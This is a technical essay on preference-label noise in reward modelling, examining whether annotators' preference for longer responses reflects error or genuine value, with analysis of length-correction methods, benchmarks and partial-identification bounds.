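The bound shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. Even careless slips would usually affect a steady share of the labels, so ordinary annotators would usually not meet this condition. Annotator 2 is the opposite of the assumed case, because their δ is the length term βg, which is nonzero in every pair with a length gap. Adding βℓ to the reward removes the need for all of these δs, and the penalty does not apply to that term. Assuming that errors are rare therefore favours annotator 1's explanation whether or not it is true.

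Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow errors to be common but assume that their rate follows a formula. They train a chatbot directly on preference pairs and estimate each pair's flip rate by logistic regression on its features. The length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. Each pair therefore has a single flip rate, whichever response is truly better. This model could describe annotators who tire of long texts and choose at random, but not annotators who favour the longer response.

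Correcting one-sided errors with a symmetric flip rate can make the estimate less accurate. A quarter of annotator 2's labels on pairs with equal content are wrong. A developer who knew this and entered 25% as a symmetric flip rate would conclude that the longer response is better 100% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates of the flip rates converge quickly, but only if the model already predicts the true preferences correctly. In experiments, they reversed 40% of the labels in a large preference dataset using rules based on features of the same kinds. Their small language model matched 70.8% of the clean test labels, compared with 54.1% for the best competing method. This large improvement was for errors that fit the assumed form.

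### Changing the errors but not the preferences

A developer can also assume that some condition, such as a time limit or expertise, changes how often annotators err without changing what they prefer. To check for errors related to length, a developer could take pairs with similar content and different lengths, and randomly assign annotators to judge them either in ten seconds or without a limit. Suppose the hurried annotators pick the longer response 75% of the time and the others 60%. If the time limit doesn't change preferences, p is the same in both groups, so at least one group makes errors. Labels collected under only one condition could not have shown this.

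The experiment adds an equation, but also a second set of unknown flip rates. If every error favours the longer response, p is at most 60%, and the hurried annotators flip at least 37.5% of the labels that should favour the shorter one. To conclude that p is exactly 60%, the developer has to assume that annotators with unlimited time make no errors.

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on an arbitrary detail, such as whether a pension plan enrols them automatically. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* (2020) shows how to identify, or at least bound, the preferences of people who choose the same option either way. Suppose each annotator judges a pair with and without the time limit, and nobody switches to the longer response when given more time. Suppose also that 60% pick the longer response both times, 25% pick the shorter one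 both times, and 15% switch. Among the consistent annotators, about 71% prefer the longer response. Among all annotators, the share is between 60% and 75%, depending on what the switchers prefer. Goldin and Reck emphasise that extending the result to the whole population requires knowing how people's preferences are related to their susceptibility to the arbitrary detail.

This method counts every consistent choice as a true preference. The developer is worried about annotators who mistake padding for substance, and if they do so at any speed, the method would count their mistake as a true preference. If the time limit made no difference, annotators might be making no errors, or only errors that more time does not correct.

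The time limit could also change preferences. Someone with ten seconds may sensibly want a response that is quick to read, and hurried annotators may not yet have formed the preference that unhurried ones report. Expertise is a weaker choice of condition because the developer can't assign it at random, and lawyers may like more detail than other readers. The developer could include pairs with known answers to confirm that the limit increases errors, and keep all the texts short enough to read in time. These checks would help, but a change in preferences can still affect the percentages in the same way as a change in errors.

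### Why filters keep systematic errors

Many practical methods make the looser assumption that a label is probably wrong if it contradicts what the model has learned from the other labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters labels this way for simulated robots that learn from preferences. It compares each label with the reward model's current prediction, then keeps labels close to the prediction, reverses those very far from it, and drops the rest.

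The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose the model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)).

If ρ is 0.1, every correct label has a loss of at most 0.1 and every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35, so the two are easy to separate. The losses overlap when correct labels are random draws, because a correct label can then favor the less likely choice. At a reward gap of 1, such a label has a loss of 1.31 even if the model is perfect. Raising ρ to 1.31 to include it guarantees only that wrong labels have a loss above 0.31.

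RIME also depends on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later, which makes scattered errors stand out early in training. A habit of choosing the longer response is itself a general pattern, so the model soon learns it too.

In 100 of annotator 2's pairs with equal content, 25 of the 75 labels for the longer response are wrong, and all 25 for the shorter one are right. A model that has learned this pattern gives the longer response a probability of 75%. Its loss is 0.29 on labels for the longer response and 1.39 on labels for the shorter one. A filter that reverses every label with a loss above 1 keeps all 25 errors and reverses the 25 correct labels for the shorter response, which doubles the errors to 50.

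The RIME paper warns that wrong selections accumulate, because they affect the model that makes the next selection. RIME reduces this problem by training the reward model before any labels arrive, using a reward for exploring unfamiliar states. A chatbot developer could similarly start from a reward model whose scores don't depend on length. Such a model might flag annotator 2's errors early on, but it would also flag annotator 1's real preference.

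### Tests with simulated teachers

The RIME paper tested its filter on uniform noise, and Li, Kethireddy and Das tested it on errors that depend on features. Simulated robots learned to walk, run or handle objects from a scripted teacher that compared short clips of movement by their true reward. The researchers reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, either at random or by a rule, and averaged five runs for each combination. One rule reversed labels on pairs of similar clips, another on pairs that differed greatly in a feature such as joint torque, and a third on pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. The table gives RIME's average final score, with its standard deviation, when 30% of the labels were wrong. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

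| Task | Uniform noise | Large feature difference | Similar clips | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 ± 177 | 625 ± 94 | 517 ± 228 | 498 ± 130 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 ± 83 | 440 ± 86 | 381 ± 106 | 182 ± 114 |
| Quadruped | 313 ± 194 | 216 ± 70 | 214 ± 135 | 195 ± 118 |
| Button Press | 2,782 ± 499 | 3,477 ± 275 | 1,306 ± 219 | 865 ± 604 |

On Walker, all three kinds of feature-dependent noise were easier than uniform noise. On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all three were harder on average, although with five runs only the 182 is clearly different from the uniform score in its row. Feature-dependent noise gave a lower score than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons, which covered eight kinds of feature-dependent noise, four noise rates and the three walking and running tasks. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty because, for one of the three kinds that mixed two rules,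 the researchers tried several mixtures and reported what they call the optimum for each task and noise rate.

Errors on pairs of similar clips can be fairly harmless, because similar clips usually have similar rewards. In the clearest example, a small vision-language model was the teacher for a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It labelled 45.8% of the pairs wrongly, mostly pairs of nearly identical images. The final score was −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same rate.

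RIME's filter did not reliably help. The researchers also ran three methods without a filter (PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF) on seven kinds of feature-dependent noise. By average final score, the best of the three beat RIME in 24 of 28 conditions on HalfCheetah, 13 of 28 on Walker and 8 of 28 on Quadruped. The paper's own summary gives worse figures for RIME, which fell short of the best method in 94%, 63% and 56% of cases respectively. Either way, the comparison is demanding because RIME has to beat three methods at once.

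Knowing the pattern of errors helped more. In a further experiment on Walker with errors on similar clips, the researchers told the learner the type of noise and its rate, and had it ignore the pairs most likely to be wrong. This learner consistently did better than RIME alone. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the type of noise is a strict assumption.

These scores measure how well particular programs learn, which is a separate question from identifiability. Under uniform noise at 40%, repeated labels would still favour the better clip in every pair, yet RIME's score on Walker fell from 848 at 10% noise to 120 at 40%. High scores under feature-dependent noise also do not show that the wrong labels could be identified from the labels alone. The researchers needed the true reward to calculate the scores. If a teacher had sincerely preferred what the altered labels recorded, the robots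 would have received the same data and learned the same behaviour, but they should have been scored differently.

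## What length-correction methods assume about error and preference

Developers who want shorter answers usually change a reward model's scores or training data until it favours long responses less. They rarely estimate flip rates. In the derivation with annotators 1 and 2, the labels determine the length coefficient β but not γ, the real value of a word. Any correction therefore has to use some value for γ, and most use zero. Some papers state the assumption behind this choice, while others leave it implicit in a training loss or in the test they use to measure success.

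### Subtracting the average reward at each length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character, often 0.001 points. In the milk question, the long response has 130 extra words, or roughly 780 characters, so it would lose about 0.8 points more than the short one. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found this penalty unreliable because reward models score on different scales. Their method takes a batch of responses that the reward model has already scored, fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length, and subtracts the curve from the scores. It needs no labels or retraining, and calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds.

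Huang and colleagues treat each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. But the average score at a given length includes both the bias and the average true reward at that length. To separate them, Huang and colleagues assume that the average true reward is the same at every length.

A reward model trained on either annotator's labels learns r + βℓ. If content is unrelated to length, the curve fitted to reward as a function of length is βℓ plus a constant, and subtracting it leaves r, up to a constant. This subtraction is correct for annotator 2, who mistakes length for quality, but it removes a real preference of annotator 1, who values length.

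If content is related to length, the method can overcorrect even for annotator 2. Suppose every extra 100 words usually add 0.5 points of useful content, and annotator 2 overrates them by another 1 point. The curve rises by 1.5 points per 100 words, and subtracting it gives a typical long response the same score as a typical short one, even though the long one is better. For such cases, Huang and colleagues add a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract. Choosing this constant amounts to choosing γ, which the scores do not determine.

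The main experiment applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy rose by 3.11 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9. The fixed penalty raised accuracy by 2.18 points. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, which Huang and colleagues count as a further success.

A near-zero correlation between reward and length can be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested the method on five reward models and also found that the overall correlation nearly disappeared, falling from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than their original length bias in either direction. The overall figure mixes prompts that call for long answers with prompts that do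 not, whereas a chatbot in training learns from comparisons within a prompt. Zero may also be the wrong target. Fein and colleagues measured correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 in reward models whose developers had trained them to have no length bias, so either that training had failed or the longer responses were often better.

### Fitting the length effect during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* removes the length effect during reward model training. It first trains a standard reward model. A small second network then learns to predict the reward from length alone, without assuming the relationship is linear. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the preference labels again, with a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

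For one reward model, the fitted curve rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. Annotators may overrate extra words up to that point, or readers may really value them.

The last stage combines two conflicting terms. The preference loss favours r + βℓ, which fits the labels best, while the correlation penalty favours a reward uncorrelated with length. The paper weights them equally. A different weighting would change how much the reward depends on length, and the labels cannot be used to determine which weighting is right.

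The paper judges success partly by whether the model is equally accurate on test pairs where people chose the longer response and on those where they chose the shorter one. With one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the longer response was chosen and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the shorter one was. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. The paper argues that the drop on the first group is not a real loss, since a model that ranked responses by length alone would score 100% there.

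That argument is sound, but equal accuracy is not a neutral target. Suppose a dataset has four equally common kinds of pairs. Apart from length, the longer response is better by 2 points, better by 0.5, worse by 0.5 or worse by 2. The length term is ln 3 in every pair. Both annotators produce the same labels, and the table shows how often the correct reward for each annotator would agree with them.

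| Correct reward | Pairs where the label favours the longer response | Pairs where the label favours the shorter response | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| r + βℓ (annotator 1) | 89% | 56% | 79% |
| r (annotator 2) | 66% | 83% | 71% |

The correct reward is more accurate where the longer response won if length has real value, and where the shorter response won if length has none, because in that case nearly all the wrong labels favour the longer response. Equal accuracy falls between these cases and suggests that length deserves partial credit, which may be true but does not follow from the data. The paper acknowledges that whether human preferences are entirely independent of length remains an open question.

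### Rewriting a response to change only its length

Length and content vary together in observed responses, so it seems better to change one and hold the other fixed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) did this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses from 50,000 pairs in which the longer response was preferred. Some rewrites added or removed filler while keeping the meaning, and others removed or changed information while keeping the length. About 940,000 rewrites remained after a classifier filtered out the failed ones.

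Kim and colleagues then looked for preferences that depended on length. A reward model compared the two original responses in each pair, then compared them again with one response rewritten to a different length. They classed a pair as length-biased if the model's choice reversed in more than half of the comparisons with a rewritten response. This happened in 47.4% of the pairs.

Suppose the rewriting works perfectly and people make the comparisons. In the milk question, both annotators pick the long response 73% of the time, because its length outweighs its worse content. If we cut it to 20 words without losing content, both pick it only 27% of the time. The test therefore classifies the pair as length-biased for both annotators. But annotator 1 has made no mistake, because they value length and so have a reason to change their choice when the response is shortened.

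The experiment identifies the causal effect of length on the observed label. Extra length can change that label by making a response better or by misleading the annotator about which response is better. The experiment measures only the combined effect, and without the true labels, it cannot show how many of the observed labels are errors.

Kim and colleagues state three assumptions: that a response divides into content and length, that a rewrite can change one without the other, and that preferences between responses of equal length reflect content. All three can be true of both annotators. The paper also treats a long response and its shortened version as equal in quality, which sets γ to zero and so determines the choice between the annotators.

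The method's training data do not determine that choice. When a long response loses to its rival after being cut to the same length, the method adds a new pair in which the rival is preferred to the shortened version. It also adds pairs of equal length in which one response has worse content. Since the responses in each pair are about equally long, the length term nearly cancels, and any value of γ fits the labels about equally well. How much the trained model rewards length then depends largely on its starting point and the training procedure.

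The results are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter response, and checked how often each reward model agreed. The original model agreed 24.9% of the time. Full retraining on the new pairs raised this to 49.3%, but training only a small set of added parameters on the same data left it at 24.8%.

This measure, which the paper calls length-controlled accuracy, is one-sided. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, and one that chose at random would score 50%, about the same as the fully retrained model. The retrained model also averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, compared with 48.6% before retraining. The correction seems to have removed much of the preference for length without making the reward model good at evaluating content.

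The chatbots trained with these reward models are better evidence. The chatbot trained with the original reward model beat a reference chatbot 28.5% of the time. The one trained with the retrained model won 32.6% of the time, with answers only slightly more than half as long.

### Putting the length requirement in the prompt

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, try to teach the reward model when length matters by keeping a response fixed and changing the prompt. If annotators chose the response, the method adds a length limit that the response breaks, such as "100 words or less" for a 150-word answer. The reward model learns to score the response lower with the limit than without it. If annotators rejected the response, the method adds a limit that the response meets, and the reward model learns to score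 it higher with the limit.

These new labels are reliable because anyone can count the words. But each comparison has the same response on both sides, so the value of its length cancels unless that value depends on the prompt. A model can learn from these labels how to treat a stated limit, but not how to value length when the prompt sets no limit. For that case, Cai and colleagues hypothesise that a model that learns to recognise length explicitly may no longer reward it by accident. But training also includes the original preference labels, which still contain the full length effect, so a flexible enough model could follow every stated limit and still reward length whenever the prompt has none.

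To test the method, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning similar. Six standard reward models agreed with the original choice in 54% to 61% of the rewritten pairs. With the new method, they agreed in 70% to 73%. The improvement required both kinds of new comparison, since models trained with only one kind agreed in 50% to 59%.

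This large gain shows that the models rely less on length. However, the test assumes that the chosen response remains the better one at any length. In the milk question, annotators chose the long response although its content was worse. If GPT-4o makes the chosen response the shorter of the two, the test keeps the original label and still counts that response as better. That is wrong for annotator 1, who preferred the response for its length, and for annotator 2, who chose it by mistake.

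### The case for rewarding length

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that setting γ to zero, which forces quality and length to be unrelated, is not always reasonable, because some instructions make length part of quality. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. A correction that ignores this difference will penalise the fuller answer even though the user wanted it.

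Bu and colleagues support the argument with measurements on the WebGPT dataset, where an ordinary reward model agreed with 62.2% of human labels. Agreement fell to 59.1% when the training data was balanced by length, and to 57.9% with ODIN, a method that trains separate scores for length and quality and then discards the length score. Their own method, which reached 63.2%, also trains separate scores but has a further component that uses the prompt to set how much of the length score to add back.

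The adaptive method also beat the ordinary model on a dataset of dialogues, 65.1% to 63.4%, but it did worse on technical questions, 59.1% to 60.7%, and with two other base models. It beat the two simpler corrections in all of these tests.

Correcting a model for an error in the labels makes it worse at predicting those labels, so the drop in accuracy is strong evidence only if the labels are correct. In the example with four kinds of pairs, a reward that rightly ignores length agrees with 71% of annotator 2's labels, compared with 79% for a reward that wrongly includes it.

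Bu and colleagues also report results for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs. In their experiments, a pair counts as length-sensitive if the annotator chose the longer response, and as length-neutral otherwise. The type therefore depends on the label, although the names suggest that it depends on the question. If a hurried annotator picks the longer answer to the garlic question, the pair counts as length-sensitive.

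The adaptive method did pick up real variation in human choices. Across four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, its reliance on length roughly followed the correlation between length and human ratings. Such variation would arise if people wanted more detail in some forums than in others, but also if they found padding harder to recognise in unfamiliar subjects, and both may be true. The argument is more convincing when the prompt shows what the user wants. If a user asks for a detailed explanation, crediting detail assumes only that the response should follow the request.

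Another defence of length is that longer responses carry more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide quality into two parts. Desirability, which does not depend on length, covers features such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, and usually grows with length. They measure it with conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

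Several experiments with GPT-4 as the judge support this view. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. But when Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%, and long answers full of unrelated details also did badly. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 responds to more than the number of words, and they count against the hypothesis of a hurried annotator who picks the longer response without reading.

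It is not evidence against annotator 2, who reads both responses and may dislike obvious repetition but still mistake subtler padding for substance. Hu and colleagues define information mass as the amount of information the annotator judges a response to have, so when an annotator overestimates that amount, the response's quality rises by definition. Entropy does not solve this problem, because an irrelevant fact can be as unpredictable as a useful one.

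Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the two parts add together. Their experiments show that changing either part affects GPT-4's choices, but not that information mass should affect them. The decomposition in post-hoc calibration has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues call the length-dependent part a bias, while Hu and colleagues call it information, and the same scores are consistent with both descriptions.

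### Whether a benchmark can confirm a correction

Many of these papers measure success on AlpacaEval, in which a language model such as GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, researchers often use a regression to remove the part of the judge's preference that depends on length, and report a length-controlled win rate. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, correcting the rewards used to train a Llama 3 chatbot raised this win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%.

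The length-controlled win rate relies on the same assumption as the correction it is supposed to test. It removes the length term from the judge's choices, which is right only if length has no real value. Otherwise, both the correction and the test ignore that value, and the test still shows an improvement.

Hu and colleagues compared this measure with human choices. They had GPT-4 answer the same prompts under different instructions, and both people and a GPT-4 judge compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. The table shows how often the new answers won.

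| Instruction | Human judges | GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled figures are further from the human ones in every row. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. This follows if the human judges were right, but if they overrated length as much as GPT-4 did, the adjusted figures could be closer to the truth. Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length instead, which brought GPT-4 within about 1 percentage point of the human judges. These comparisons cannot settle the disagreement about length, because the answers being compared are similar in length.

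Human votes can at least show whether a reward model exaggerates people's preference for length. Huang and colleagues ranked chatbots using reward models and compared the rankings with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. Length calibration raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.906 to 0.951 for a reward model called FsfairX, but lowered it from 0.868 to 0.822 for one based on Qwen2. The first result suggests that FsfairX weighted length more heavily than voters did, but neither result shows how much weight voters should give it.

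On benchmarks with known answers, the measured effect of a length correction depends on which pairs the benchmark includes. If the better response is usually shorter, almost any correction that favours shorter responses will raise accuracy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reweights training pairs, tested a version that based the weights only on the length gap. This raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The gain may not carry over to pairs in which the better response is longer.

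A higher ordinary win rate with shorter answers is more persuasive, because a judge that favours length would tend to lower the win rate of shorter answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a chatbot trained on data labelled by the corrected Qwen2.5-7B reward model gave answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 when the uncorrected model labelled the data. Its ordinary win rate was 67.3%, up from 61.7%, so GPT-4, the judge, must have favoured something other than length in the shorter answers.

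Penalising length may push a model toward another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Models trained without the penalty showed neither change. The paper suggests that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score poorly. A judge that favours confident answers might rate the resulting responses well despite the lower accuracy.

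The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of test responses can rule out such a failure, even if the testers know the true reward of each response. The proof uses four starting chatbots with the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. After training, one chatbot has improved cleanly, another has improved but picked up a different bias, a third has picked up a different bias without improving, and the fourth has simply become worse. The test cannot distinguish them because the trained chatbots write responses unlike those in the test set.

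According to a second proof, measuring the trained chatbots' own responses is enough to tell these four outcomes apart, provided the true reward and the list of features that deserve no credit are known. None of the 30 published works the paper surveys reports all the required measurements. The paper acknowledges that preference data do not fully identify either the true reward or the list, and notes that developers who decide to correct for a feature have already put it on that list.

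## What can still be concluded without identifying the error rate

Every length correction depends on γ, the real value of a word, but the labels do not determine it. A developer can state a limit on how often annotators err and work out every γ that fits the labels under that limit, instead of choosing one. Economists call this partial identification because the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value.

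### The range under a capped flip rate

Suppose we are willing to assume that neither flip rate is above some number m. The general equation is still

q = (1 − e₊)p + e₋(1 − p).

The true probability p is lowest when errors have added as many positive labels as the cap allows and removed none, so that e₋ = m and e₊ = 0. It is highest when e₊ = m and e₋ = 0. Solving for p in each case shows that it lies between

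(q − m) / (1 − m) and q / (1 − m),

cut off at 0 and 1.

If annotators pick the longer response 75% of the time and their error rate is at most m = 10%, the probability that the longer response is truly better is between 72% and 83%. Any pattern of errors within that limit therefore leaves a real preference for longer responses. If m is 30%, the range is 64% to 100%. If m is 50%, the range starts at 50%, so errors alone could explain why annotators pick longer responses more often.

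*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a general version of these limits for language models that label text. For yes-or-no labels the limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data under some permitted pattern of errors. The paper also shows that, without a cap on the error rate, a method that always reports an interval and whose interval contains the truth 95% of the time must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, however many labels it has.

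The direction of the preference is settled when the lower limit is above one half, which happens when

m < 2q − 1.

2q − 1 is worth reporting by itself because it is the flip rate at which error alone could explain the majority. The table lists this rate for the human choices measured by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by Singhal and colleagues.

| Choice | Share of labels | Direction settled if flip rates are below |
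|---|---|---|
| Response formatted as a list, when only one is | 65.5% | 31% |
| Longer response, technical questions (Stack) | 59.6% | 19% |
| Longer response, open-ended questions (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 11% |
| Response with jargon, when only one has it | 54.4% | 9% |

With a cap of 10% on the error rate, we could conclude that the response with the list really was better in most of the pairs in the first row, but we could not conclude the same about jargon. The result for lists would not show that the list itself made the response better, since responses with lists may also have better content.

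These shares describe a whole group of pairs, so the cap only has to hold for the group's average flip rate. Flip rates can vary in any way within the group, so the method tolerates feature-dependent noise. But a cap on the average may not hold for part of the group, just as annotator 2's average flip rate in a length band gave wrong estimates for the pairs inside it.

### What exactly the cap limits

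"At most 10% error" can limit either the error rate within each true class or the share of all answers that are wrong. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design that connects two older models of survey error, distinguishes these limits. The second is weaker. If at most 10% of all labels are wrong, and annotators pick the longer response 75% of the time, the true share can be anywhere from 65% to 85%. At the lower end, the shorter response is truly better in 35 of every 100 pairs, and annotators mislabel 10 of those 35. That is a flip rate of 29%, which a 10% limit within each class would rule out. A developer who has measured only the overall share of wrong labels has to use the wider range.

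Knowing the direction of the errors narrows the range. Mondal and Wang consider surveys in which only one group misreports, such as people who receive food stamps and deny it. If annotators err only in favour of the longer response, then e₊ is zero and p cannot be above q. With a 10% cap, the range shrinks from 72–83% to 72–75%.

Mondal and Wang also combine a cap with their method of varying something that affects the true answer but not the errors. Annotator 3's flip rate does not depend on content, so they can vary the content gap. For a pair with equal content, varying the gap from −1 to 1 gives a range of 32% to 87%, a 50% cap alone gives 50% to 100%, and using both gives 50% to 87%.

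Economists have applied such limits to real surveys. Molinari developed a general method for turning restrictions on error rates into ranges of possible values in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (2008), and used it to study which pension plans people have. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) bounded the poverty rates of ten European countries, using an upper limit on the probability of misclassifying a person as poor or not poor.

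### Where a defensible cap could come from

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the cap on the error rate, which we cannot confirm from the noisy labels. A 10% cap for pairs with equal content rules out annotator 2, who flips half of the labels that should favour the shorter response in those pairs. Anyone who proposes the cap therefore needs other evidence that annotators do not make this mistake.

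Mondal and Wang suggest taking caps on the error rate from earlier studies, administrative records or theory. Earlier studies can mislead if the conditions differ. Mondal and Wang cite research in which the rate of misreporting food stamps was 23% in one US survey and 50% in another that asked about the same programme. For preference data, the low flip rates that researchers have measured on obvious pairs would be poor caps for subtle pairs.

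A clean subset is a better source if it resembles the pairs in question. Chen and colleagues recommend using a confidence limit from the validation sample instead of the measured rate, and computing it on different items from those that supply q. In the earlier example, experts found flip rates of 40% and 5% in two samples of 400 pairs. Adding about two standard errors gives caps of 45% and 7%. With separate caps, the lower limit for p uses the first and the upper limit uses the second:

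(0.75 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 55% and 0.75 / (1 − 0.07) ≈ 81%.

This interval is much wider than the 60% to 68% that the same expert labels gave before, but the earlier one required the flip rates to be the same in the rest of the data, and this one only requires them to be no higher. The longer response is still preferred more often than the shorter one. If the experts share the annotators' mistakes, both caps are too low.

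When annotators err in a simple way, we can use a theory of the error to put an upper bound on the flip rate. If we assume that at most a fifth of annotators choose by length without reading, and that the others make no errors, the flip rate is at most 20%, though it is doubtful that the others make no errors.

Comparing two groups of annotators can test the caps assumed for their error rates. Suppose crowdworkers pick the longer response in 75% of a set of pairs, and specialists pick it in 60% of the same pairs. If error rates are capped at 30% for crowdworkers and 10% for specialists, the true share of pairs in which the longer response is better must be 64–100% based on the crowdworkers' labels and 56–67% based on the specialists', so it lies between 64% and 67%. With a 10% cap for both groups, the crowdworkers' range would be 72–83%, which doesn't overlap with the specialists'. If both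 groups were trying to meet the same standard, at least one cap would then have to be wrong.

This comparison allows the groups' errors to be correlated, whereas methods based on repeated labels usually require them to be independent. Chen and colleagues had three language models label toxic text. Giving each model its own limits produced a final range about half as wide as counting the models' votes did.

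### Errors that are equally likely in both directions

The results are stronger if a pair's flip rate e is the same whichever response is truly better. Errors then only pull the observed probability towards one half. If q is above one half and e is at most m, where m is below one half, the true probability lies between

q and (q − m) / (1 − 2m),

again cut off at 1. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) derives a range of this form, with a mirror image below one half in case most labels are wrong. For q = 0.75 and m = 0.1, the range is 75% to 81%.

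The labels alone therefore determine the direction, no matter how the flip rates vary from item to item. Menon and colleagues, who published the final version of this result in 2018, also show that a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2e, where e is the highest flip rate of any item. This limit is 1.25 times the excess error on noisy labels if e is 10%, and 10 times if e is 45%.

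Even when noise leaves each item's majority label unchanged, it can change which items have the larger margins. In one example, the flip rate is half the true probability that an item is positive. An item that is positive with probability 95% then receives positive labels 52% of the time, while one at 75% receives them 56% of the time, so the second item looks like the clearer case.

Menon and colleagues prove that noise preserves the order if errors are most common near ties and never become more common farther from them. They tested this on simulated data, flipping labels as often as an ideal Bradley–Terry annotator picks the worse response. A classifier trained on 5,000 noisy labels correctly classified 99.46% of new items.

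### How a reward model can lose a correct majority

The guarantee about majorities assumes that the learner can make a separate prediction for each item, and Menon and colleagues point out that the guarantee can fail for a more restricted model. A reward model is restricted in this way because, for any three responses, the reward gaps for two of the pairs determine the third gap by addition.

Suppose three responses to one prompt have true rewards of 1.8, 1.4 and 0. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that they flip 45% of the labels, in both directions, when comparing the first response with the third. Perhaps both of these responses are very long, so tired annotators choose between them almost at random.

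| Pair | Better response truly wins | Flip rate | Better response observed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First against second | 59.9% | 0 | 59.9% |
| Second against third | 80.2% | 0 | 80.2% |
| First against third | 85.8% | 45% | 53.6% |

The better response still wins most of the comparisons in every pair. But if the dataset compares each pair equally often, a reward model trained on it ranks the second response first.

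Training minimizes the loss by matching each response's predicted number of wins to its observed number. A response with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by their observed wins. With one comparison per pair, the second response wins 0.401 + 0.802 = 1.20 comparisons on average, and the first wins 0.599 + 0.536 = 1.13. The fitted rewards are about 0.66, 0.75 and 0. A chatbot trained on them would learn to prefer the second response, even though its true reward is 0.4 lower than the first's.

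Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This holds whether labels depart from the Bradley–Terry model because of mistakes or differences in taste, and it explains Xing's earlier example of uneven attention.

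The reversal requires a flip rate above about 35% on the third pair, which has the largest reward gap. If the flip rate depended only on how close a pair was to a tie, and was highest near ties, the first response would do better than the second against every opponent and would still rank above it. Xing's loop test would detect the problem here, because no set of rewards fits the log-odds of all three pairs.

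The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If annotators compared the first two responses more than about 1.35 times as often as each of the other pairs, the first would rank highest again. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that simpler models, which restrict rewards to a weighted sum of features, can contradict majorities even when every pair is equally common. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make it respect majorities.

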